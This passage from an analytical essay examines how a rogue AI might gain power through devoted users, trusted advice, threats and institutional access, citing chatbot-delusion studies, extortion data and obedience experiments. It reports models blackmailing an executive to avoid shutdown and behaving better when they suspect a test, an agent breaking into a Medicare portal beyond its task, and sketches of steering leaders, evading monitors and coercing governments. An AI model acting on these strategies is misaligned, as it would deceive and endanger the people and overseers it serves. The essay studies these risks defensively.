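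Small improvements in persuasion could change the starting number a great deal. Suppose willingness to help an AI follows a bell curve, and only the most willing person in 100,000 would take serious risks for it. Then suppose a more persuasive AI raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people vary. The share of people above the old midpoint rises from 50% to 69%, but the share willing to take serious risks rises about eightfold, from 10,000 to about 83,000 people in a billion. Nobody knows whether willingness follows such a curve, but the example shows how a modest average effect can come with a much larger change at the extremes.

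The AI also has to find its followers. An escaped system that approached strangers at random would have to contact about 100,000 people for each follower it found. A trusted chatbot could pick out likely followers from what users tell it about their jobs, grievances and loneliness, though its developer can search the same conversations.

### How common strong attachment is

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

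Neither number is a count of followers. The same person can appear in both, and when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. People developed psychosis and mania long before chatbots existed, so the first figure does not show how many cases ChatGPT caused or made worse. OpenAI was worried about attachment that leads users to neglect their friends, well-being or obligations, but a user can do that without being willing to commit a crime for a chatbot.

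The two rates imply very different numbers of people in a single workplace. If the employees of a 5,000-person company resembled ChatGPT's users, seven or eight would show signs of strong attachment in a given week. If only one person in 100,000 is completely devoted, there is about a 5% chance that the company employs any such person.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people had acted on what an AI told them. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. These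 cases include people who sent messages Claude had drafted for them and then regretted it, which is very different from working for an AI.

Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. They also found a few users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this may have been role-play, but signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or felt attached to it.

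Claude distorted people's beliefs mostly by agreeing with them, and less often by inventing falsehoods. Users typically arrived with a suspicion or a grand idea, asked for confirmation and built on each reply. They also rated these conversations more favourably than average. Companies use such ratings in training, so a model can learn to flatter people without having any aim of its own. A misaligned model with the goal of gaining followers could flatter people deliberately, and its developer might find it hard to distinguish this from flattery learned in training.

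### People who acted

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, an AI girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". Krook thinks a person who wrote such replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires only slight encouragement.

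But Chail was already preparing his attack before he met Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the dates. Chail told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge a massacre by British troops in Amritsar in 1919. He applied for a post in the Grenadier Guards to get closer to the Queen. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days before his arrest. According to Dulcie Lee's BBC report *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (2023), the judge concluded that Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic, and gave him nine years in custody.

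Chail told a psychiatrist that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. But Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live, and he said that remembering this in the castle grounds made him give himself up. Chail wanted incompatible things, and the messages look like the output of software that agreed with whatever he seemed to want. They are evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an intention, but not that it can create one or carry out a plan.

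In another case, the chatbot may have contributed more. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He then became so erratic that he entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. One case can't show that ChatGPT caused the illness, because first episodes of mania are common at that age anyway. But an AI that tried to use him to lobby politicians would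 have had his help for only a few weeks, and he would have been unconvincing.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, the study shows what such conversations are like but not how common they are. The chatbots implied in 21% of their messages that they were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages. Many users feared a company would erase "their" chatbot, and some turned against the developers. One threatened to kill people at a company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

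Moore and colleagues give two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who disclosed violent thoughts. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still feed delusions in similar ways when tested on real conversations from 18 people. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting ten homicides in less than two years. Even if all the allegations were true, ten would be very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and nobody has suggested that the homicides served a common purpose.

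### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attached users have also acted together. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers, then retired it on 13 February 2026 with two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages.

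The campaigners' reasons were only partly emotional. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with GPT-4o, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) likewise traces the protest to people's reliance on GPT-4o for their work and their attachment to it as a companion. It adds that private complaints became a public protest because the company left users no choice.

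The protest helped to win GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT, but no more than that, even though posting peaked around the final retirement. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, most of whom never joined the campaign on X. Some users built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but these could only imitate GPT-4o because OpenAI kept the original. The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a trait that attracted GPT-4o's defenders partly survived in those models.

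There is no sign that GPT-4o organized any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. The warning seems right, since a company may hesitate to withdraw a model that people love, whatever the model's aims. A rogue AI could go further by telling each supporter whom to write to and what to say. But OpenAI controlled the servers, and people who want to save a model have no power over it unless some of them work at the company that runs it.

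### Is slightly better than human enough?

Some people who expect an AI takeover argue that the AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than the best humans. Salespeople, preachers and cult leaders each win over only some kinds of people. An AI that had mastered all their styles could choose the right one for each listener, and so win over far more people than any of them. It could also support several ambitious politicians at once, abandon the ones who failed and concentrate on those who were rising. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could wait for opportunities in many countries.

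In a more modest version of the argument, the AI is likeable rather than brilliant. Five capable people who would never have trusted one another might work together because each trusts the same AI. One might befriend a politician, another might get the AI more computing power, and a third might discredit its critics. The AI would not need to plan all this, because the five could take much of the initiative themselves.

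AI already changes opinions more than champion debaters do, at least in text, but it has not taken over anything as a result. That counts against the simplest form of the argument. The 2025 experiments also cast doubt on the idea of a style for every listener, because information about the listener made little difference. But those experiments used single conversations about policy, while a cult leader may work on a recruit for months, so the team of five remains untested.

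An ambitious person who rises with an AI's help also faces rivals with their own advisers, donors and AI systems, and people learn to resist tricks they have seen before. The famous dictators are the few who succeeded among the many who tried. Backing many candidates improves an AI's odds, but every candidate who knows about the AI and then fails becomes a possible witness.

### What cults could and could not do

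The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995, as well as trained scientists, a great deal of money and a leader whom some members would kill for. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. In 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police raided the cult's buildings within days and later arrested its leader. Aum had enough devoted followers to carry out mass murder, but it never came close to governing Japan.

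An AI might make up for some of a cult's weaknesses. It could give better technical advice than Aum's scientists did and direct members who had never met. Lone attackers such as Chail have commitment but lack the organization that a capable AI could supply. But the AI could not easily prevent the police response that follows an attack.

The nearest thing to a cult around AI so far has been much less effective than Aum. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) retells The Verge's reporting on "spiralism", researcher Adele Lopez's name for a pattern in thousands of conversations in which users described contact with a mystical force called the Spiral and chatbots urged them to spread the word. Some users started websites, newsletters or custom bots, but many of their accounts drew little or no response. Some seemed to be writing for the training data of future AI systems instead of for people.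 The believers apparently had intense relationships with their own chatbots and much weaker ones with each other.

These cases suggest that devotees can give an AI some limited power. One devotee may be enough to cause serious harm, and a few thousand can make a company hesitate to retire a model. Ruling requires reliable work from very many people, and nothing in the record suggests that devotion to a chatbot could supply that. A few stable, well-placed devotees could still matter a great deal, especially at an AI company, where one engineer might be able to copy the model or weaken the system that monitors it. They would also attract less attention than the people in these studies, who became known because something had gone wrong.

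### The adviser who is nearly always right

A leader may follow an AI's recommendations without being attached to it. If its advice has been good for years, following it is sensible, and ignoring it may put the leader at a disadvantage against rivals who follow their own AIs' advice. The AI might also summarize the leader's documents, prepare meetings and assess the other advisers. It could then influence a decision without arguing for it, by leaving out a report or casting slight doubt on someone who had noticed a problem.

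A good record gives less protection than it seems to. For someone who starts with no opinion about an adviser, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next piece of advice is right, after $n$ correct pieces in a row, at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 200 correct answers, the formula gives a 99.5% probability that the next answer will be correct. But this holds only if the next question is like the earlier ones. An adviser with its own agenda could answer honestly 200 times and lie on the 201st question, when the answer matters to it.

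Spot checks have a similar weakness. If the leader independently checks a share $c$ of the advice, chosen at random, and every check exposes a lie, the chance of catching an adviser who lies $k$ times is

$$1-(1-c)^k.$$

If a leader checks one piece of advice in ten, an adviser who lies once has a 10% chance of getting caught, while one who lies 20 times has an 88% chance.

Sceptics reply that leaders have always had advisers like this. Experts exaggerate the threats in their own field, favour their own institutions and hold political views, yet they do not end up ruling. Even a hostile agent at a leader's side may gain little control. Günter Guillaume, an East German spy, became a personal aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt in the early 1970s. He passed on secrets, but East Germany did not govern West Germany through him. His arrest in 1974 led Brandt to resign, and East Germany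 lost a chancellor whose policy towards it had suited it well.

This reply works well for AI systems that resemble today's specialists, because a minister can compare what an AI, a civil servant and an angry rival say. It works less well if the AI is better than all these people at nearly everything and also writes the minister's summaries of what the others say. Guillaume could work in only one office, but copies of one model could advise the minister, the opposition and the journalists who report on both. If events then moved too fast for people to follow even with help, leaders might have to defer to the AI's competence on almost every question, whether or not it was especially persuasive.

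Developers will probably restrict what their models say about the most sensitive subjects, such as whether the models are misaligned. These restrictions help only if training and testing work on a model that has reasons to hide its aims. They also don't stop a model from making many smaller recommendations that are each defensible but together give it more access than anyone intended.

Advising decision-makers is probably a better route to power for a rogue AI than attracting devotees. Decision-makers already have authority, they stay well enough to use it, and relying on good advice makes them look competent to those around them. No AI is known to have steered a leader this way. Leaders can make it harder by checking all advice whose effects would be difficult to reverse, rather than a random sample, and by getting second opinions from people or systems that the first adviser did not choose.

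## Threats, fear and obedience

Threats work only if people trust the AI enough to expect that giving in will make them safer. But a person can obey a threat while hating whoever made it, whereas a devotee has to love the AI and a minister has to rely on it. Coercion therefore looks like the natural tool for a rogue AI that is widely distrusted.

### What a threat has to promise

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book on Cold War strategy, distinguishes coercion from brute force. Brute force can smash a door or kill a guard, but it cannot get the guard to type in his password, because he has to do that himself. Schelling's example of coercion is an arm hold that hurts a prisoner whenever he stops walking, so that he walks to jail himself. An AI that depends on people for labour and access needs this kind of cooperation, however destructive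 its weapons are.

A painful hold gets a prisoner to walk because the pain stops when he does. Someone who expects to die whether or not he obeys has no reason to obey. Schelling argued that every threat needs a matching assurance, spoken or not, that the harm won't come if the victim complies.

Suppose that refusing a demand brings harm $H$ with probability $p$. Complying costs $C$, and the harm still comes with probability $q$. The expected loss is $pH$ after refusal and $C + qH$ after compliance, so complying is better only if

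$$C < (p - q)H.$$

With $H = 100$, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, a demand is worth meeting only if the loss from complying is less than 10. If the threatener became more trustworthy and $q$ fell to 0.1, the limit would rise to 50, even though the threat would be no more frightening.

A rogue AI would probably face a high $q$. It has no history of keeping promises, no court would enforce them, and anyone who suspects it wants power will expect more demands. If people think it will hurt them whatever they do, its threats give them little reason to obey.

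Two things still work in the AI's favour. First, if the harm $H$ is enormous, even a small difference between $p$ and $q$ can justify a large concession. With $H = 10{,}000$, a difference of 0.01 makes it worth meeting a demand that costs 99. Second, $C$ includes only what the victim personally loses or cares about. If an AI threatens a technician's children to get onto a network, he may lose very little himself by agreeing, even if the consequences for everyone else are terrible. A government that receives the same demand has to count the whole cost.

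Greater strength does not solve the AI's problem of convincing people that it will show restraint if they obey. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so, because a strong challenger can always make further demands. They tested this on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands controlled by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which side was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam.

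On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.45 and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. On balance, people were less willing to resist a stronger China. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.35, left belief in the threat unchanged, and made people about 13% less willing to resist. These results support the idea that people weigh both the threat and the assurance, but a survey about islands cannot show how a frightened government would behave.

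An AI could try to earn a reputation for restraint by making small demands and keeping its word. But each new victim would have to learn how the AI treated earlier ones, and an AI that is still hiding can't publicize that.

### Threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The table shows how often the targets complied in full.

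| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

States choose whom to threaten and what to demand, and a nuclear power may demand more or threaten only the most stubborn opponents. The pattern therefore doesn't show that weapons make threats fail. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser suggests another reason for it. A weak state may resist because giving in once would give it a reputation for being easy to push around. A strong challenger could make up for the harm to that reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but its strength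 makes it more likely to misjudge how much is needed.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, tried to correct for such selection and still found that nuclear states' demands were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They argue that threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the punishment with little damage to its own interests, and that nuclear weapons allow neither. An AI that could kill millions but had no soldiers or robots would have the same difficulty. Killing the staff of a chip factory would not give it control of the factory, and it might need the staff.

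Nuclear threats sometimes work. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) put the success rate at 30% and expect that being able to do far more damage than the opponent helps in crises whose outcome is not already settled. An AI might accept those odds if it could survive the target's refusal.

Sechser's data also leave out *deterrent* threats, the kind an AI would be most likely to make. A deterrent threat tells the other side to leave things as they are ("don't switch off our servers"), whereas the *compellent* threats he counted demand a change ("build us a robot factory"). Many scholars think deterrent threats succeed more easily, because the target can comply by doing nothing, with less humiliation and less fear that one concession will lead to the next. The poor record of compellent threats is therefore more reassuring about an AI that needs people to do new work than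 about one that only needs them to leave it alone.

### Extortion by strangers

Online extortionists resemble a rogue AI more closely than states do. Their victims can't see them, they have no army, and nobody can sue them for breaking a promise. Ransomware gangs used to make money mainly by encrypting a victim's files and selling the key. Many now just steal the files and threaten to publish them.

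Most victims of cyber extortion refuse to pay. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which draws on cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, reports that 19% paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, down from 36% two years earlier. Among victims who faced only data theft, 15% paid. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that rates rose slightly in the third quarter but stayed near those lows. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports that at a second firm, GuidePoint, the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, though the firm handled only 29 cases in the latest quarter. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that the rate fell from 78.9%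 in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025.

Broken promises are part of the reason. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which someone reportedly paid a gang to delete data stolen from the software company Klue. A second gang also had samples of the data, and Klue's customers faced new threats. Then chat logs leaked from a third gang, Silent Ransom Group, revealing the names of several victims who had paid to keep their names out of the news. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, tells company boards to ask whether payment would change the probability, timing or severity of future harm, which is very close to asking whether $p - q$ is large enough.

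When a gang encrypts files, the victim can check whether it keeps its promise to restore them, because the key either opens them or does not. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, and that 72% of state and local government bodies did. Some of the gap between these figures and Coveware's may come from the different samples, and losing access to files can also do more immediate damage than a leak. But the comparison fits the formula. An AI that had locked a hospital out of its systems could prove it had kept a promise to restore access, but it could not prove that it would never attack again.

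Victims also seem to learn. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid after the CL0P gang's first mass data theft in 2021, when companies knew little about what paying would achieve. CL0P has since repeated the method four times, and Coveware argues that the method has become less effective.

Extortion can be a large business even when only a small share of victims pay. In the third quarter of 2026, the typical payment among Coveware's clients was $400,000. As with persuasion, a low success rate limits an AI much less if it needs only one of several people to comply, though every victim who refuses can report the threat to the police.

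### Obeying a voice

The "digital arrest" scams that spread through India in the 2020s exploit the fact that a person alone at home may have nobody to ask for advice, while a company facing extortion has lawyers, insurers and advisers. A caller claims to be a police or customs officer and accuses the victim of smuggling or money laundering. He orders the victim to stay on a video call, sometimes for days, to tell nobody, and to transfer money to an account for "verification". India's home ministry counted 123,672 digital-arrest scams and related crimes in 2024, three times as many as in 2022, with losses of about 19 billion rupees. That year S. P. Oswal, the chairman of a large textile company, sent scammers 70 million rupees (more than $800,000) after a fake online hearing with a man posing as India's chief justice.

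These callers make their assurances believable by posing as the police. People believe that the police can arrest them but will leave them alone if they prove their innocence. A rogue AI that nobody would trust under its own name could also pose as a trusted institution. It could run many such calls at once and keep each victim talking. However, the figures count successful frauds and related crimes, so they do not show how many people hung up.

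Psychologists have tested obedience to distant or artificial authorities more directly, though without threats:

| Experiment | Who gave the orders | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram, electric shocks | A scientist in the room | 65% |
| Milgram, electric shocks | The same scientist, by telephone | About a fifth |
| Hofling and colleagues, drug overdose | An unknown "doctor", by telephone | 21 of 22 nurses |
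| Rank and Jacobson, drug overdose | A "doctor", by telephone | 2 of 18 nurses |
| Cormier and colleagues, renaming files | A person in the room | 86% |
| Cormier and colleagues, renaming files | A small humanoid robot in the room | 46% |

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), participants believed they were giving another volunteer stronger and stronger shocks on a scientist's orders. Obedience fell sharply when the scientist left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. Some participants told him they were raising the voltage when they were not. An AI that gives orders from a distance would have the same difficulty unless it had a camera or some other way to check what people were doing.

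Distance mattered much less in a hospital. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger telephoned nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was in fact harmless. Of the 22 nurses, 21 prepared to give it before a researcher stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug that nurses knew well and let them consult colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not go through with it. The comparison suggests that knowledge and a second opinion protect people better than suspicion of a voice on the telephone does. Digital-arrest callers seem to understand this, since they forbid their victims to speak to anyone.

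In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Derek Cormier and colleagues asked 27 people to rename thousands of computer files by hand, and a robot or a person urged them on when they tried to stop. Nearly half of those with the robot continued for the full 80 minutes, even though some of them thought the robot might be broken. The experiment was small, the task was dull but harmless, and participants knew that a university was responsible for the robot. People might be much less willing to do something dangerous for a machine that nobody had put in charge.

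### Models that chose blackmail

AI systems have tried coercion in laboratory tests. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told it to use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

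In a report partly reprinted for a survey in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to act in harmful ways such as blackmail, though it knew of no such case in real use at the time. The results show that models could think of coercion by themselves and choose it. The percentages do not show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary work, because the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down.

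Newer models do much better on these tests. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, describes almost no such behaviour. But the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it said it believed the situation was real (55%) than when it said it was in a test (7%). The improvement may be real, but a low score from a model that recognizes the test is weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

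None of these tests measured whether people give in, because the executive did not exist. A real one would have had good reasons to refuse. The AI could use the secret again the next time he wanted to replace it. He could also have asked a colleague to disconnect it, which would have stopped it from carrying out the threat unless it had already arranged for the message to go out. And the blackmail note would prove that the system had gone rogue. An executive who cared more about his marriage than about the company's software might still have agreed to delay the replacement, since a delay would have done him almost no harm.

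### Why a whole population obeys

An AI could gain some access by threatening people one at a time, but to rule, it would need millions of people to keep obeying. La Boétie pointed out that a ruler cannot punish everyone at once. People obey anyway, partly because no one wants to be the first to stop.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how people's decisions to act can depend on how many others are already acting. Imagine 100 people in a square. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rebelling before they will join in. One person has a threshold of 0, the next 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person rebels alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rebelling.

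If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still rebel, but nobody else would be willing to join just one rebel, so the revolt would end there. An almost identical crowd would then produce a lone protester, whom the police can lead away, instead of a general uprising.

The economist Timur Kuran added that people hide their thresholds. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the revolutions in Eastern Europe, he argued that people who dislike a regime praise it in public out of fear, and so persuade one another that it is popular. He called this *preference falsification*. It can keep a hated government in power for decades, but the government can then collapse within weeks once a few people show what they think. In a survey Kuran cites, taken after the East German regime fell, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them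 completely by surprise.

An AI could rule by fear without making most people afraid of it directly, by keeping each of them unsure whether others would join a revolt. But a quiet population would not prove that its rule was secure, because a small accident could set off an unplanned revolt.

Surveillance helps a ruler by revealing the thresholds that people hide from one another. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, but could still listen to only a fraction of what people said. Shulman told Patel that AI would remove this limit, because billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and AI systems could monitor all of them. In Granovetter's crowd, an AI with that information could stop the revolt by bribing, frightening or detaining one person with a low threshold. It could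 also stop news of the first protester from reaching the second.

Real crowds are harder to control than this. If two people had each threshold instead of one, no single arrest would stop the revolt. People also respond to friends and neighbours, not just to the total number of rebels, so trouble can start in many places. A ruler who knows about a protest also needs someone to break it up. The Stasi knew about the marches in Leipzig in October 1989, and the government had police and soldiers ready, but they did not open fire on a crowd of about 70,000. Surveillance gives an AI much more power once it also has automated police and soldiers that will not hesitate.

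### Threatening everyone

Shulman thinks that an AI that could credibly threaten to kill most of the people in the world would bargain with governments much as a nuclear superpower does, not as a criminal does. He thinks a government that wanted to destroy the data centres running its rogue AI systems might hesitate if doing so could lead to the deaths of most of its citizens.

Patel objects that governments should accept even that loss, because an AI that wants to take over will use any delay to complete its takeover. He thinks $q$ in the formula is close to 1. Shulman replies that leaders would not know this. They would have to choose between near-certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. The AI could ask only that they not interfere while it built up its own robots and factories. It could spare countries that surrendered and let the others see the difference,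 or threaten individual leaders as well as their nations.

His answer is persuasive for the first decision. The harm is so large that a modest chance of survival could justify a major concession, and a deterrent demand like leaving the servers alone seems the easiest kind to meet. His answer is less persuasive about what follows. Each month of delay would make the AI less dependent on people and so give it less reason to keep its promise. A government that understood this would count the loss of its last chance to resist as part of $C$. It might still give in, since people often accept a later disaster to avoid an immediate one.

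Shulman calls the threat a starting position in the bargaining and says the AI would also need other sources of power, such as allies, hacking or robots, to take over. The threat also has to be believable. Much as Heninger argued, an AI that still needed human workers would destroy its own support by carrying out the threat, so leaders might doubt the threat and refuse to comply. Shulman notes that an AI may not care about losing individual copies, which would make retaliation a weak deterrent, but this applies only once the surviving copies could rebuild without people.

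### Fear that unites people

Threats can also turn people against whoever makes them. Gallup found that 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush in the days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 90% did two weeks later. Schelling recalls that during the German air raids of 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. Most did not, and the raids did not push Britain towards surrender.

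People under attack tend to stay with whatever organization already commands them, so fear of an enemy does not always produce resistance. After the Second World War, American investigators found that Allied bombing had badly damaged the morale of German civilians, but that they had mostly kept working. They were tired and frightened, but their own government was closer than the Allies and could punish them. This tendency helps governments against an AI that threatens from outside, but it would also help an AI that already ran the police, the payroll and the food supply.

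The American public is already uneasy about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published the next month found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. An AI that openly threatened people would confirm a fear that most Americans already have, so political leaders would not need long to convince voters that the danger was real.

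Expressing concern to a pollster is much easier than accepting blackouts, lost income or deaths to shut down an AI. Opinion also varies between countries. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. Governments that distrust one another might blame a rival for the threat, or accept a private offer of safety from the AI. The AI could then divide people as Cortés did, using fear as well as rewards.

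Private threats avoid most of this reaction. A technician or minister who receives one may not know anyone else has, and so faces the same problem as the people in Granovetter's square. Employers and governments can reduce the pressure by making it safe to report blackmail, even when the secret is embarrassing or the victim has already complied once. They can also require a second person's approval for dangerous actions, so the AI has to frighten two people, either of whom might report the threat.

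## How institutions give AI access and lose the ability to refuse it

If an institution no longer requires a person's approval, an AI does not have to deceive or frighten that person. Institutions may remove the requirement themselves, for ordinary business reasons, in four steps. They give an AI system access because it is useful, fail to notice when it misuses that access, come to rely on it so much that shutting it down would be too disruptive, and replace the staff who could have refused its instructions. Documented incidents from 2026 show the first two steps. The case for the last two is more speculative and draws on failures of ordinary software, the history of coups and arguments about what AI might change.

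### One permission at a time

An AI agent that orders supplies needs at least an account and a way to pay. Its employer grants these because the agent would be useless without them, and each permission may look harmless. The danger often comes from combinations. Suppose a firm lets an agent change suppliers' bank details when suppliers ask for this by email. If a person handles the email, she can compare each change with the request. If the agent handles the email too, it can invent a request and send the money anywhere. Among $n$ permissions there are

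$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so an agent with 20 permissions has 190. A manager who approves the 20 one by one may never think about the pairs.

Most pairs of permissions are harmless, and institutions know how to separate many of the dangerous ones. Banks have long kept the person who enters a payment apart from the person who approves it, and software can enforce this rule more strictly than an office manual. But separating permissions removes some of the agent's usefulness to the firm. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a core benefit of agents is that people have to specify less and the agent has more freedom in how it works.

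An agent can also reach systems whose owners never agreed to let it in. In two well-documented cases from 2026, an AI company gave its agent a task and an internet connection, and the agent reached the systems of a public body that had no say in the decision.

### A breached portal and a false tip

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

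The known harm was small. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted anything or set up lasting access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said he believed no personal information had been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

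The delay was much more serious:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 15 September | 88 |
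| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI had sent its email to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had taken "way too long". The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has given it another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

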